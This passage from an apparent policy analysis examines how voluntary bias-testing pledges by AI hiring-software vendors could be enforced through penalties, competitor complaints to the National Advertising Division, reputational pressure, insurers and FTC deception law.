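Naming who decides on penalties prevents cases from going unresolved. The chemical association's board consisted of executives from chemical companies, who might go easy on a member because their own company could be next, or treat a competitor too harshly. Competition law also often limits how far rivals can punish each other, so a scheme should get legal advice before it starts. King and Lenox recommend that "informed outsiders" administer sanctions. For hiring software, a panel of these outsiders would need the right to see test data and at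 least one member able to interpret it.

The panel would have a harder time getting information than researchers did in the chemical industry. The law made every large plant report its emissions, which is how we know that Responsible Care had disappointing results. No comparable public register covers bias in hiring software, so a code for AI vendors could fail for years without anyone being able to show it.

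Publishing cases shows buyers whether the panel ever rules against anybody, and shows other members how the panel interprets the rules. The chemical association's closed meetings may have embarrassed some chief executives, but customers learned nothing from them. A scheme can also send serious cases to a regulator, as the nuclear industry's safety body did twice with its own assessments of power plants.

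Finally, the penalty has to be large enough to deter the vendor. If the scheme catches half of the vendors that skip their tests, the $120,000 deposit creates an expected loss of $60,000, slightly more than the $56,000 that a vendor gains by skipping. The deposit is 6% of the example vendor's annual revenue, which is a lot for a small company to set aside. Better checking would allow a smaller deposit, of about $63,000 if the scheme caught 90% of breaches.

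Expulsion costs the scheme nothing to set up, but it is a weak threat when the scheme is new. If all 49 other members run their tests, membership brings a vendor $196,000 a year in extra profit. A 50% chance of being expelled for a year then costs the vendor an expected $98,000, which is a good reason to run its own tests. If only ten others run theirs, membership is worth $40,000 a year, and the same chance of expulsion costs an expected $20,000. A new scheme therefore needs deposits or fines until its reputation makes membership valuable enough that members fear expulsion.

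## Finding who would complain, with evidence from advertising

A fine deters nobody if no one ever brings a case. In the rule for when a pledge binds, *r* is the chance that somebody acts on a breach. It depends on whether anyone has both the means and a reason to complain. American advertising has many potential complainants, because companies are keen to complain about their competitors.

The advertising industry founded the National Advertising Division in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation. The Division belongs to BBB National Programs, a non-profit organisation independent of the government, and judges whether national advertising is truthful. It counts claims on a company's own website as advertising, so a pledge on a vendor's website could qualify. It has reviewed at least one promise about future conduct, the meat company JBS's claim that it would reach net zero emissions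 by 2040.

### How a challenge works

Any company, consumer or non-profit can file a challenge. The challenger writes a letter that lists the disputed claims and explains why they mislead people, and attaches whatever evidence it has.

Companies also pay a filing fee that depends on their revenue. Frankfurt Kurnit's *NAD Updates Filing Fees for 2025* lists the rates for partners of BBB National Programs. Partners with revenue below $250 million pay $8,000 for a standard case, $12,000 for a fast single-issue case, and $24,000 for a complex case. The largest partners pay $38,400 for a standard case. Non-partners pay more. In 2021, a small non-partner paid $10,000 for a standard case, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *NAD Announces Updated Filing Fees for 2021*. The Division can waive the fee for a challenger that can't afford it.

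The advertiser then has to show that it had a reasonable basis for its claims. This is useful when outsiders can't observe what a company does. A challenger who suspected that the example vendor had skipped its bias tests wouldn't have to prove it, because the vendor would have to produce the test reports. The American Bar Association's *Self-Regulation of Advertising in the United States*, a 2015 assessment by lawyers and companies that use the system, supported this arrangement and also supported letting the advertiser keep parts of its evidence confidential from the challenger, who may be a direct competitor.

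The Division's lawyers meet each side separately and decide which messages an ordinary member of the audience would take from the advertisement, including implied ones. A fast case takes 20 business days. In a standard case, the decision comes 20 business days after the final meeting.

Many advertisers drop their advertising claims before a ruling. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2025) reports that this happened in half of the ten decisions released in May 2025.

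An advertiser that loses can appeal to a five-member panel of advertisers, advertising agency staff and academics. A challenger that loses needs permission to appeal, and must show BBB National Programs a substantial likelihood that the panel would reach a different result. Few companies appeal, perhaps because the standard fee was $33,750 in 2021 and appeals rarely succeed. The panels heard eight appeals in 2025 and upheld the Division's decision in all of them.

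The advertiser must also state whether it will follow the recommendations. If it agrees but the claim keeps running, the Division can open a compliance case. The Division can't fine anyone, so when an advertiser refuses to take part or to comply, the Division refers the case to a government agency that can enforce the law, usually the FTC but sometimes another federal agency or a state attorney general. The Division also issues a press release and may report the advertisement to the platform that carried it, such as Facebook.

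### Why competitors make good watchdogs

A toothpaste company can test a rival's whitening strips in its own laboratories, and it may win customers if the rival has to withdraw a false claim. A shopper has no laboratory and little to gain. Consumers can also file challenges with the National Advertising Division, but they brought none of the 143 cases it closed in 2025, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). Competitors brought 106, public interest groups brought three, and the Division opened the other 34 itself.

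Competitors' complaints are usually justified at least in part. The Division's records show 65 cases brought by competitors in which the advertiser's claims were wholly supported, partly supported, or changed or dropped. The claims were wholly supported in only five of them. The Division was at least as good at choosing cases, since none of the 24 comparable cases it opened itself ended with the claims wholly supported.

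Competitors' main advantage is therefore that they bring many more cases, and pay to do so. The Division had only a director and six or seven lawyers at the time of the 2015 assessment, so it could hardly have watched the whole market alone. Competitors also keep watching after they win. Of the 24 compliance cases the Division closed in 2025, 23 came from competitors' challenges.

The mobile phone companies show how persistently a rival can complain. AT&T (2025) counted at least 16 decisions against T-Mobile's marketing in four years. AT&T is a competitor, but even a much lower count would suggest that losing did little to deter T-Mobile. An advertiser that loses has to stop making the claim, but it pays no fine and can make a new claim the next day.

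AT&T publicised its count in a television commercial and a press release. The Division objected because its rules forbid companies from using its decisions for promotion, as Telecompetitor's *AT&T and BBB National Programs Headed to Court Over T-Mobile Advertising* explains. AT&T sued, and while the suit was pending, T-Mobile declined to answer a new challenge from AT&T about its network's capacity. The Division announced it would refer T-Mobile to the FTC. AT&T dropped the suit in December 2025 after the Division agreed to retract its cease-and-desist letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025).

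The rule against promotion probably makes advertisers more willing to take part, since a company that loses won't see the decision in its rival's next commercial. But it also reduces the challenger's reward and means that fewer customers hear about the false claim.

### What a 97% compliance rate covers

Supporters of the system usually cite compliance rates of 95% to 97%, and Olshan's *NAD Expands Its Referral Processes to Include Attorneys General* gives the higher figure. These rates come from the programme and people who work with it, and they cover only the advertisements that somebody challenged. Suppose companies run 1,000 misleading advertisements, competitors challenge 100 and the advertisers withdraw 97. The compliance rate is 97%, but 903 misleading advertisements are still running.

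The Division's records for 2025 suggest a slightly lower rate, with 12 referrals to government, or 8% of closed cases. Some of those advertisers refused to take part at all, and the 97% figure may exclude such companies. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives an average of 12 referrals a year from 2013 to 2020 and five a year from 2021 to 2024, so referrals in 2025 returned to the earlier level.

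The best figures on what happens next are several years old. In an article for BBB National Programs, Alexander Goldman, a lawyer at the Division, examined 38 referrals that the FTC had closed.

| Outcome | 2015–2016 | 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The advertiser returned to the Division | 9 | 4 |
| The advertiser changed or dropped its claims | 5 | 9 |
| The FTC investigated but took no further action | 1 | 2 |
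| The FTC took no action | 4 | 4 |

In 27 of the 38 cases (71%), the advertiser either changed its advertising or went back to the Division, which might still have ruled in its favour. Goldman left out open cases and those outside the FTC's jurisdiction, so the share of all referrals that produced a result was probably lower. Large payments were rare. In one case that went to court, the sellers of a supplement for grey hair agreed to pay $391,335, almost three years after the referral.

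Outcomes since then are harder to trace, because the FTC investigates in private and doesn't always publish a letter when it finishes. In 2025 the head of its consumer protection bureau, Christopher Mufarrige, said the agency would keep accepting referrals, according to GALA's *Inside NAD 2025*.

The FTC's involvement matters most for companies like the example vendor. About two-thirds of the advertisers in the 2017–2018 referrals had never taken part in a Division case before. A small company is much less likely to ignore a call from a government lawyer than a letter from a body it has never heard of.

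### The codes on food and alcohol

Promises about advertising food to children have a worse record. In 1978 the FTC proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary food during children's programmes. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts that the *Washington Post* mocked the plan and Congress curbed the agency's powers. Food companies later wrote voluntary rules instead, and in the United States many large ones joined the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative, which began in 2006. BBB National Programs runs this initiative too, so its results can't be blamed on a less experienced organisation.

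*The impact of initiatives to limit the advertising of food and beverage products to children* (Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein, 2013) reviewed research from several countries. Industry-sponsored reports found very high compliance with voluntary codes, while peer-reviewed studies found that children still saw a lot of advertising for unhealthy food. A later American study, *Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer, 2015), put 80.5% of the food advertised to children on television in the poorest nutritional category. It found no significant improvement since the companies had adopted their pledges.

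The industry's reports and the independent studies could both be accurate, because they measured different things. The industry checked whether companies followed their own rules. Each company in the American initiative could choose its own nutrition standards until the end of 2013, so a company could keep its promise to advertise only "better" food by setting a standard that its sugary cereals already met.

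Alcohol codes have a similar problem. *Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2017) reviewed 96 publications. These included 19 studies that assessed advertisements against a particular code, and all 19 found content that could be harmful to young people. The review also found that young people's exposure to alcohol advertising had grown even as companies complied better with limits on the audience.

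The way the industry wrote those limits helps explain this. For much of the 2010s, the main American codes allowed an alcohol advertisement if at least 71.6% of the expected audience was 21 or older, roughly the share of the population old enough to drink. A programme with 10 million viewers could therefore carry alcohol advertisements even if 2.8 million of them were under 21.

Competitors had little reason to object. If a cereal company wins a complaint that a rival's cartoon reaches too many children, the stricter reading of the rule will also apply to its own cartoons. By contrast, a toothpaste company that gets a rival's false claim withdrawn can keep making its own true claims. Children can't be expected to complain, and their parents can't easily find out what share of a programme's audience is under 12.

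The comparison is a little unfair to the food and alcohol codes. Researchers judged them by what children saw, whereas the Division's supporters judge it by whether advertisers obey its rulings. The Division might look less impressive if somebody measured how much misleading advertising remains. The food companies' own reports also showed excellent compliance, so a high compliance rate is weak evidence unless the buyer knows who wrote the rules and who looked for breaches.

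### Rulings on claims about AI

The National Advertising Division has begun to review claims about AI products, including products sold to businesses. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) concerns an AI assistant for office software. Microsoft's website stated that 67%, 70% and 75% of users "say they are more productive" after successively longer periods of use. The figures came from a survey of 885 business users, who rated how strongly they agreed with statements about the product's benefits.

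The Division found that such exact percentages and periods suggested a measured improvement, which a survey of opinions couldn't support. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. This was strict, since the claim was worded as a report of what users say. Microsoft disagreed with some of the Division's conclusions but agreed to follow the recommendations. By the same reasoning, the example vendor shouldn't use a survey of satisfied recruiters as evidence that its software is fair.

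Microsoft also argued that its customers could ask questions during a sales process that typically lasted about nine months. The Division replied that later conversations can't correct a misleading claim that attracted the customer, and that business buyers are entitled to accurate advertising too. Both points would help an employer who relied on a vendor's website.

Microsoft won on other claims. The Division accepted that Copilot could summarise and draft documents as advertised. It also accepted that undisclosed limits on file size didn't matter to most users, because Microsoft's internal data showed that few people reached them.

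In another case, a company advertised a baby monitor as "AI-Powered" and able to detect crying and laughter. National Law Review's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* (2026) reports that the monitor contained an AI chip, but the company's internal tests showed about 89% accuracy for laughter and 78% for crying. The Division recommended that the company clearly disclose the product's limits. A parent could not have known those percentages, and a rival would have had to buy the monitor and test it to measure its accuracy.

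Both cases show that the Division can get a company to hand over internal evidence, which a check on the example vendor's bias tests would require. But the Division opened both cases itself, as it did every other AI case in 2025. Rivals may have chosen not to complain because the products were new, or because they were making similar claims and did not want scrutiny.

Rivals sometimes challenge smaller technology companies that sell to businesses. In 2026 Project Applecart twice challenged the marketing of Pinpoint Targeting, a service that aims advertising at particular decision-makers. In July the National Advertising Division recommended changes to claims that the technology had "found" people on LinkedIn (BBB National Programs, 2026). In September the service's owner, Rational 360, withdrew its claim to hold a patent on the technology, according to *Following National Advertising Division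 Challenge, Rational 360 Voluntarily Discontinues Pinpoint Targeting Technology* (BBB National Programs, 2026). Applecart had seen the LinkedIn advertisements, and anyone can search for a patent, but a rival cannot look up whether a vendor ran its bias tests in April.

### Who would complain about the example vendor

A rival of the example vendor might not think a challenge is worth the money. Suppose it pays a $10,000 fee and spends another $20,000 on lawyers and staff time. If a ruling makes four of the vendor's 40 customers leave, and ten rivals are equally likely to win each of them, the challenger can expect to gain 0.4 customers. If each customer pays $50,000 a year, that is $20,000 a year in revenue. If half of this is profit, the challenger needs three years to recover its costs, while each of the other nine rivals can expect the same revenue without paying for the challenge.

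Mobile phone companies have a much better reason to complain because there are only a few large ones. If the example vendor had just two rivals, the challenger could expect to win two of the four customers and would recover its costs in about seven months.

A rival may also worry that complaining will draw a complaint in return. In 2025 Oral Essentials and GuruNanda, which both sell tooth-whitening products, challenged each other's claims. A vendor that doesn't run its own bias tests would be unwise to risk this by challenging a rival.

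The vendor's customers can't see the tests, and they have mixed motives. An employer that discovers bias in its screening software may have a legal problem of its own, so some employers would rather not know. Customers are more likely to complain about misuse of their own data, because they are the ones harmed.

Rejected applicants have the best reason to object, but they also have the least information. Many don't know that software scored them. Even a candidate who receives the notice that New York City requires can't tell whether the vendor kept its promise.

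Even a successful complaint to the Division might not help applicants. The vendor could end the case by deleting the sentence about quarterly tests from its website. That would satisfy a rival and stop misleading future buyers, but the vendor still wouldn't be testing its software. Whether the FTC could do more depends partly on the legal test for deception. A code that fines vendors for not running the tests would be more useful to applicants, as long as somebody reports the breach.

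### Giving people the means and a reason to complain

A vendor or an industry scheme can make complaints more likely by giving potential complainants whatever they currently lack.

| Who | Means | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rival vendors | A low fee, and public deadlines for test results | A share of the offender's fine |
| Employers | Access to the test reports and the log of human reviews | A refund if the vendor broke its promise |
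| Unions and job-seekers' groups | A notice to every applicant that names the vendor and links to its pledge | Their members' interest in fair treatment |
| The vendor's own staff | A confidential way to contact the scheme's panel | Protection from dismissal, and perhaps a reward |
| Researchers | A test account that works like a customer's | A reward, and permission to publish |

Lower fees are possible. Ad Standards, Canada's advertising body, charges a company $1,500 to $2,000 plus tax to file a complaint against another advertiser, according to its *Advertising Dispute Procedure Fee Schedule* (2026). A meeting to resolve the dispute costs extra. A scheme could also refund the fee to anyone whose complaint succeeds, so that the fee would discourage frivolous complaints without penalizing valid ones.

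Rewards work best when a breach is easy to find. Suppose a scheme pays $12,000, a tenth of the forfeited $120,000 deposit, to the first person who reports a breach. Anyone could earn this by noticing that a vendor had missed its publication date. The same reward wouldn't persuade a researcher to spend $20,000 on an independent bias test. If one vendor in four had biased software, the researcher would need a reward of $80,000 to break even on average. The scheme would spend less by commissioning those tests itself.

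Groups that represent applicants could be especially valuable because they can collect many people's experiences and notice patterns that no individual would see. Non-profits already bring cases to the Division on behalf of people who aren't their customers. Olshan describes a challenge by the Lawyering Project, a reproductive rights organisation, against a pregnancy centre whose advertisements mentioned abortion although it offered none. The Lawyering Project commissioned a study which concluded that the centre's website was likely to deceive visitors. The centre never responded, and the Division referred the case to the Massachusetts attorney general. A group that wanted to do the same for job applicants would need money for testing, and probably a fee waiver.

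The vendor's staff need the least help finding evidence, since in a company of twelve nearly everyone would know if the bias tests had stopped. But a complaint from a team that small would be hard to keep anonymous, so a promise of confidentiality may not reassure anyone. Staff would find it more convincing if the vendor had to forfeit its whole deposit for retaliating.

The scheme should still do some monitoring of its own. When the Division chooses cases to open, it considers whether consumers can evaluate the claims themselves, and hiring software would be a good candidate on that basis. If 50 vendors each paid $2,000 a year, the scheme could afford five independent bias tests at $20,000 each. Each vendor would then have a one in ten chance of being tested each year. That is low, but complaints could help the scheme decide which vendors to test first.

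## Estimating what bad publicity would cost a small vendor

People often argue that companies keep their promises because they fear for their reputations. In the rule for when a pledge binds, the money lost through a damaged reputation is part of *L*, the money a vendor loses if somebody acts on a breach. For a little-known vendor, bad publicity may add almost nothing to *L*.

Bad publicity costs a company money only if someone notices the breach, someone reports it, buyers see the report and recognise the name, and those buyers then leave. These chances multiply, so a single very small one makes the expected loss tiny. The table uses invented figures for two sellers of hiring software that stop testing for bias, one with annual revenue of $1 billion and the other, the example vendor, with $2 million.

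| | Large vendor | Example vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an outsider notices within a year | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that the press then reports it | 50% | 5% |
| Share of buyers who see the report and recognise the name | 80% | 10% |
| Share of those buyers who leave | 5% | 20% |
| Expected loss of yearly revenue | 0.6%, or $6 million | 0.01%, or $200 |

The example vendor saves $60,000 by skipping the tests, and its expected loss from bad publicity is $200. These guesses could easily be wrong, but even large errors wouldn't change the conclusion. If the example vendor were as likely as the large one to face discovery and press coverage, its expected loss would still be only $6,000. A bias test costs about the same whatever the vendor's size, but a small vendor has much less revenue to lose.

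### Who notices and who reports

According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a harm reaches a public database of AI incidents only if somebody detects it and recognises AI as the cause, and a record of it survives and reaches a person who will report it. The harms most likely to reach the database are sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, with English-speaking victims who complain loudly. A skipped bias test is less likely to be recorded because it produces no dramatic event or loud complaint.

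Companies rarely report their own AI incidents. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 AI incidents and compared 1,901 of them with the filings that US securities law requires of the companies involved. The companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). A twelve-person vendor would normally not make these filings.

Outsiders pay most attention to well-known companies. Five of them (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounted for 76% of the 1,901 incidents, partly because their products have so many users and partly because the comparison left out companies that don't file with the US securities regulator. Allmendinger and colleagues also warn that incident databases rely on media coverage and over-represent large companies. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that journalists tend to cover surprising or controversial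 incidents. A two-point gap in pass rates at a little-known company is therefore unlikely to attract coverage.

It may get harder. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine.

Everyone recognises a large company's name, but the bad publicity from one incident may still be too small to matter to its business. Allmendinger and colleagues give the example of a misleading AI-generated image in Google Search, which may be trivial compared with Alphabet's revenue.

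### The climate targets that companies missed

Large companies have also broken precise public promises with few consequences. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The companies had reported each target, with a number and a date, to CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures.

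Of these companies, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets and never disclosed the outcome. Some may have replaced them with more ambitious ones. But where the researchers could work out the result from reported emissions, 63% of these targets would have been failures. If that rate held for all 320, about 200 companies failed without saying so, more than twice the 88 known failures.

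The media covered three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. All three companies had already acknowledged the failure in their own sustainability reports, as 26 of the 88 did. Keeping quiet was therefore the best way to avoid bad publicity, since the media covered about one in nine of the companies that acknowledged failing and none of the 62 that didn't.

Jiang and colleagues found no significant share price reaction when companies missed their targets, no significant worsening in media sentiment or environmental scores, and no significant rise in environmental proposals from shareholders. Media sentiment and environmental scores had improved when companies first announced the targets, so companies received credit in advance and mostly kept it even if they missed the targets. Companies that set targets in later years also tended to have worse environmental records, which is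 what we would expect if companies had learned that announcing a target carried little risk.

This is a serious problem for the argument from reputation, because the conditions were unusually favorable to it. The companies were larger than average, their promises were measurable, and anyone interested knew when to check. The example vendor's customers have none of these advantages.

However, a finding of no significant reaction doesn't prove that failure costs nothing. If a typical company's share price moves by about 3.5% over three days for unrelated reasons, a study of 88 failures would probably miss an average fall of half a percent, which is $50 million for a company worth $10 billion. The study also didn't measure whether customers or employees left.

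The result is also weak evidence about failures that become widely known, since so few did. The media covered only three, including those at Kraft Heinz and FedEx, which were named in headlines about the missed targets. Their shares fell by 5.8% and 4.2%, respectively, relative to what market movements would predict, from the day before the article to ten days after it. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are too few to rule out coincidence, but these cases are consistent with bad publicity hurting companies.

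The researchers also considered whether people had forgiven the failures because the targets were ambitious or because of the pandemic, and whether investors had already reacted to earlier progress reports. None of these explained the results. The main exception was MSCI, a rating agency that gave lower environmental scores to companies that had missed easy targets.

### Whether the victims are customers

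A study of British financial firms gives better evidence on what happens once misconduct becomes public. Until about 2011, the UK's financial regulator announced an investigation only when it had finished, and published any fine at the same time. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) uses 40 of these announcements, including three from the London Stock Exchange, to measure how much the value of each company's shares fell beyond the cost of fines and compensation. It treats this extra fall as the loss of reputation.

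The extra fall averaged 1.4% of the company's value, nearly nine times the fine, but its size depended on who the victims were. It averaged 2.3% in the 26 cases where the company had wronged its customers or investors. In the 14 cases where the victims were outsiders, for example when a bank had weak controls against money laundering, there was no significant loss.

This is probably because customers who learn that a company cheats its customers expect to be cheated too, while those who learn that it harmed strangers have less reason to worry about themselves. If so, the example vendor risks more by misusing its customers' data than by skipping bias tests, except where employers worry that rejected applicants will sue them.

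The study covers only fourteen cases, and the companies had an average market value of more than £23 billion, so the percentages don't apply to a small software company. But the pattern matches most earlier research. In a VoxEU column, the researchers conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders, because the market won't add a penalty of its own.

### What AI startups said about their principles

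Business partners may have more influence over a small vendor than the general public does. The most direct evidence comes from *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), which surveyed 225 AI startups in early 2021. Almost half had fewer than eleven employees.

The survey found that 58% of the startups had a set of ethical AI principles. It also asked whether startups had ever given anything up to follow them. Among all the startups in the analysis, 23% had turned down business, 21% had stopped using some training data, and 7% had dismissed an employee. More than half of those with principles had done at least one of these things, but many had done none.

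A vendor that has never refused a sale on principle may still be sincere about its principles. A startup that sells invoice-sorting software, for example, may never have received an offer that its principles forbade. But a buyer can learn more from a vendor that can describe a sale it refused than from one that can only show its written principles.

Startups that shared data with large technology firms were 23 percentage points more likely to have turned down business, 15 points more likely to have dropped data and 10 points more likely to have dismissed someone. Startups with experience of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, were 18 points more likely to have dropped data.

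The survey can't establish that powerful partners and strict laws make startups behave better. Large technology firms may prefer to work with startups that were already careful. The GDPR result has a further problem, because a startup could count as experienced by having deleted data to comply with the law, and it might have mentioned the same deletion in answer to both questions.

Only 6% of startups responded, and founders whose startups had principles may have been more likely to reply. If only a third of the startups that didn't respond had principles, the true figure would be about 35%, not 58%. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and location, but they could not adjust for how much a founder cared about ethics or verify the answers.

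A larger version of the survey produced similar figures. Impink (2024) reports in *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* that 59% of startups had principles, based on 376 responses (a response rate of 8%). According to *Start-ups and AI ethics*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, 40% had never given anything up to follow their policy. The similarity is only mildly reassuring, since the same kinds of founders may have ignored both surveys.

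*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies covering companies of all sizes, most of them based on interviews with people who work on AI. Four of the studies asked workers to compare different ethical concerns, and privacy came first in all four, which the reviewers attribute partly to privacy law. A few studies of regulated fields such as finance, healthcare and human resources found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or the experts to do it. Studies published after 2023 describe more established testing, so this may be improving, but a buyer of hiring software should still ask who does the testing.

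### Investors

An investor can refuse to invest more in a vendor or cut ties with it, as Y Combinator did with Delve. Some also ask about ethics before they invest. RFK Human Rights reports that the venture capital firm Radical Ventures puts a clause in its term sheets (summaries of the terms on which it will invest) asking startups to adopt a policy on the ethical use of AI. A startup can satisfy that clause by copying somebody else's policy.

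*Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% of the 56 venture investors surveyed thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. The organisations behind the survey promote responsible technology, and the investors who answered may be unusually interested in it.

Evidence on funding is more useful. In the larger startup survey, having an ethics policy was unrelated to later funding, but taking several practical steps, such as hiring expert advisers or finding more representative data, was related to it. The relationship was weak for startups that had taken one such step and significant for those that had taken three or more. Investors may be rewarding good conduct, or well-funded startups may be able to afford more of it.

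The earlier survey is inconclusive. The abstract of *Ethical AI Development* links funding from institutional investors to having principles, but in the paper's simplest regressions, startups with that funding were about 25 percentage points less likely to have them. The abstract of the later conference version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups*, leaves out the claim about investors.

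Even an investor that cares about ethics would have to take the founders' word about the bias tests, unless it has a board seat or a right to inspect the records. A vendor funded by customers' fees may not have any investors to please.

### Model suppliers and insurers

The company that supplies a vendor's underlying model can hurt the vendor faster than press coverage can, by cutting off access. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that an AI teddy bear called Kumma had discussed sexual fetishes with its testers. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI suspended access for the toy's maker, the Singapore company FoloToy. OpenAI told reporters that its rules against harming minors apply to every developer that builds on its models, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. FoloToy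 stopped selling the toy and announced a safety audit.

The punishment seems to have been brief. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that FoloToy was selling the bear again later that month, after what the company called a full week of review. Its customers could choose from OpenAI's newest models, although neither company confirmed that the suspension was over. Kumma could also use a model from Mistral, a rival supplier, so FoloToy might have been able to keep selling the bear without OpenAI.

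The case shows that an obscure company can face serious consequences, but the harm was very easy to notice and report, because anyone could buy the bear for $99 and talk to it, and a toy that talks to children about sex makes a memorable headline.

OpenAI was also enforcing its own rules rather than FoloToy's promises. A supplier might cut off the example vendor for using its model illegally, but it has little reason to care whether the vendor keeps a voluntary promise to run quarterly tests. The supplier could in theory notice when the test applications stopped, since they would pass through its servers, but nobody there would be checking for them.

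An insurer has a more direct interest, because it might have to pay if an applicant sued the vendor for discrimination. It could ask about bias testing before offering cover, and might refuse to pay a claim if the vendor had answered falsely. A broken promise could then cost the vendor money even if no customer heard of it. A buyer can ask to see what the vendor told its insurer about testing.

But insurance also protects the vendor from some of the cost of its own carelessness, unless careless vendors pay more. To price policies that way, an insurer needs to know how often biased software leads to claims. Public data won't help much, since one of the main incident databases is probably missing many incidents, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

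### When one unhappy customer is enough

Small vendors are arguably more vulnerable to bad publicity than large ones. Alphabet can withstand a bad headline, but a company with a handful of customers may not survive losing one of them. A customer that discovers a breach itself may leave even if the press never reports it.

How much this matters depends on how the vendor's revenue is divided among its customers. Suppose half of each customer's fees are profit and a satisfied customer would stay for three more years. The table shows how likely a customer's departure must be for the example vendor to lose more, on average, than the $60,000 a year it saves by skipping its tests.

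| Who would leave | Profit lost over three years | Yearly chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| One average customer, paying $50,000 a year | $75,000 | 80% |
| Ten average customers who hear about it from each other | $750,000 | 8% |
| One large customer, paying $600,000 a year | $900,000 | 7% |

A vendor with 40 average customers who never talk to each other has little to fear from any one of them. It would have good reason to keep testing if a single employer provided 30% of its revenue, or if its customers all belonged to the same association of hospital recruiters and compared notes every month. The GovAI Coalition could give American local governments a similar way to compare notes on their vendors.

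Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, shows how such customers can react. Its clients include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). After hackers broke into its systems in 2026, at least one major client paused its work with the company. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* identifies that client as Meta, which had not commented publicly. Mercor is far from small, and the breach was a security failure, not necessarily a broken pledge. But the clients' own secrets may have been at risk, so Meta had a strong reason to act before any public outrage.

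Customers also have to be able to leave. An employer may have connected the vendor's software to its own records, trained its recruiters to use it and paid for the year in advance. If switching would cost $40,000 in staff time, the employer might complain but still renew. Contract terms can make switching cheaper, but the employer also needs a better vendor to switch to, which rules out rivals that don't test for bias either.

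An important customer helps hold a vendor to a promise only if the customer wants that promise kept. A large employer might be happy for the software to reject applicants without human review, because that saves its recruiters time. If the employer provides 30% of the vendor's revenue, the vendor may find it easier to break its promise to applicants than to annoy the employer.

A buyer can therefore ask what share of the vendor's revenue comes from its largest customers, how much notice those customers must give to leave, and which of them have asked to see the bias results. A small employer with little influence over the vendor can benefit if a large customer reads those results every quarter and would leave if the vendor stopped sending them.

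## Judging whether a broken pledge would count as deception in law

No law requires the example vendor to promise quarterly bias tests. But once the vendor publishes that promise, deception law applies, because it forbids misleading statements in trade, including false statements about a company's own practices. Government agencies could in principle act where customers and journalists don't, since agencies can demand internal records and don't need to profit from a complaint.

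### The American test

The main American rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. In a letter to Congress that it still uses as its policy, the FTC (1983) explained that a deceptive practice has three elements:

- A company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
- It is likely to mislead people who interpret it reasonably.
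- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The FTC doesn't have to show that the statement misled anyone or that the company meant it to. Its examples of deception include failing to perform promised services, so a broken promise about future conduct can qualify.

Whether an interpretation is reasonable depends on the audience. The FTC would judge an advertisement aimed at doctors by how a doctor would understand it, and a hiring vendor's website by how an employer would. A company isn't responsible for every odd misunderstanding. In the letter's example, an American baker can sell Danish pastry even if a few customers think it comes from Denmark. But if a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one, even if only a significant minority of readers would read it that way.

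The FTC generally ignores honest statements of opinion and puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. It would generally ignore "we care about fairness" because the sentence describes an attitude and wouldn't lead an employer to expect any particular test. An opinion can still be deceptive if the company doesn't hold it or if buyers would reasonably take it to imply a fact. The FTC also judges a page as a whole, so "we care about fairness" above a chart of invented test results would be part of a deceptive page.

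"We test our software for bias every quarter" is a factual claim about what the company does, so it is either true or false. The FTC presumes that express claims like this are material, on the theory that companies wouldn't make them if buyers didn't care.

The letter also says the FTC will hesitate to bring a case when a product is cheap, people buy it often and they can easily judge it for themselves. Sellers of such products need repeat customers and have little reason to lie. Hiring software is expensive, employers buy it rarely, and they can't see whether the vendor ran its tests.

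### Applying it to the example vendor

| Statement | What would make it deceptive | The vendor's best defence |
|---|---|---|
| We care about fairness. | Very little | No reasonable employer would expect a particular action |
| We test our software for bias every quarter. | The vendor skips a quarter and leaves the sentence on its website | It ran some sort of test, however small |
| We do not train on customers' data. | The vendor uses applications to train a model | What it did wasn't "training" |
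| A human reviews every rejection. | The software sends rejections that nobody has read | The employer knew its own recruiters weren't reading them |

A vendor that runs its quarterly bias test on only 50 applications could still be acting deceptively if a reasonable employer would expect the test to be capable of finding bias. Nor can the vendor choose a narrow meaning of "train" after the fact if many employers would have understood the word more broadly. Deception law therefore partly meets the need for an independent interpretation of broad promises, but only if somebody brings a case.

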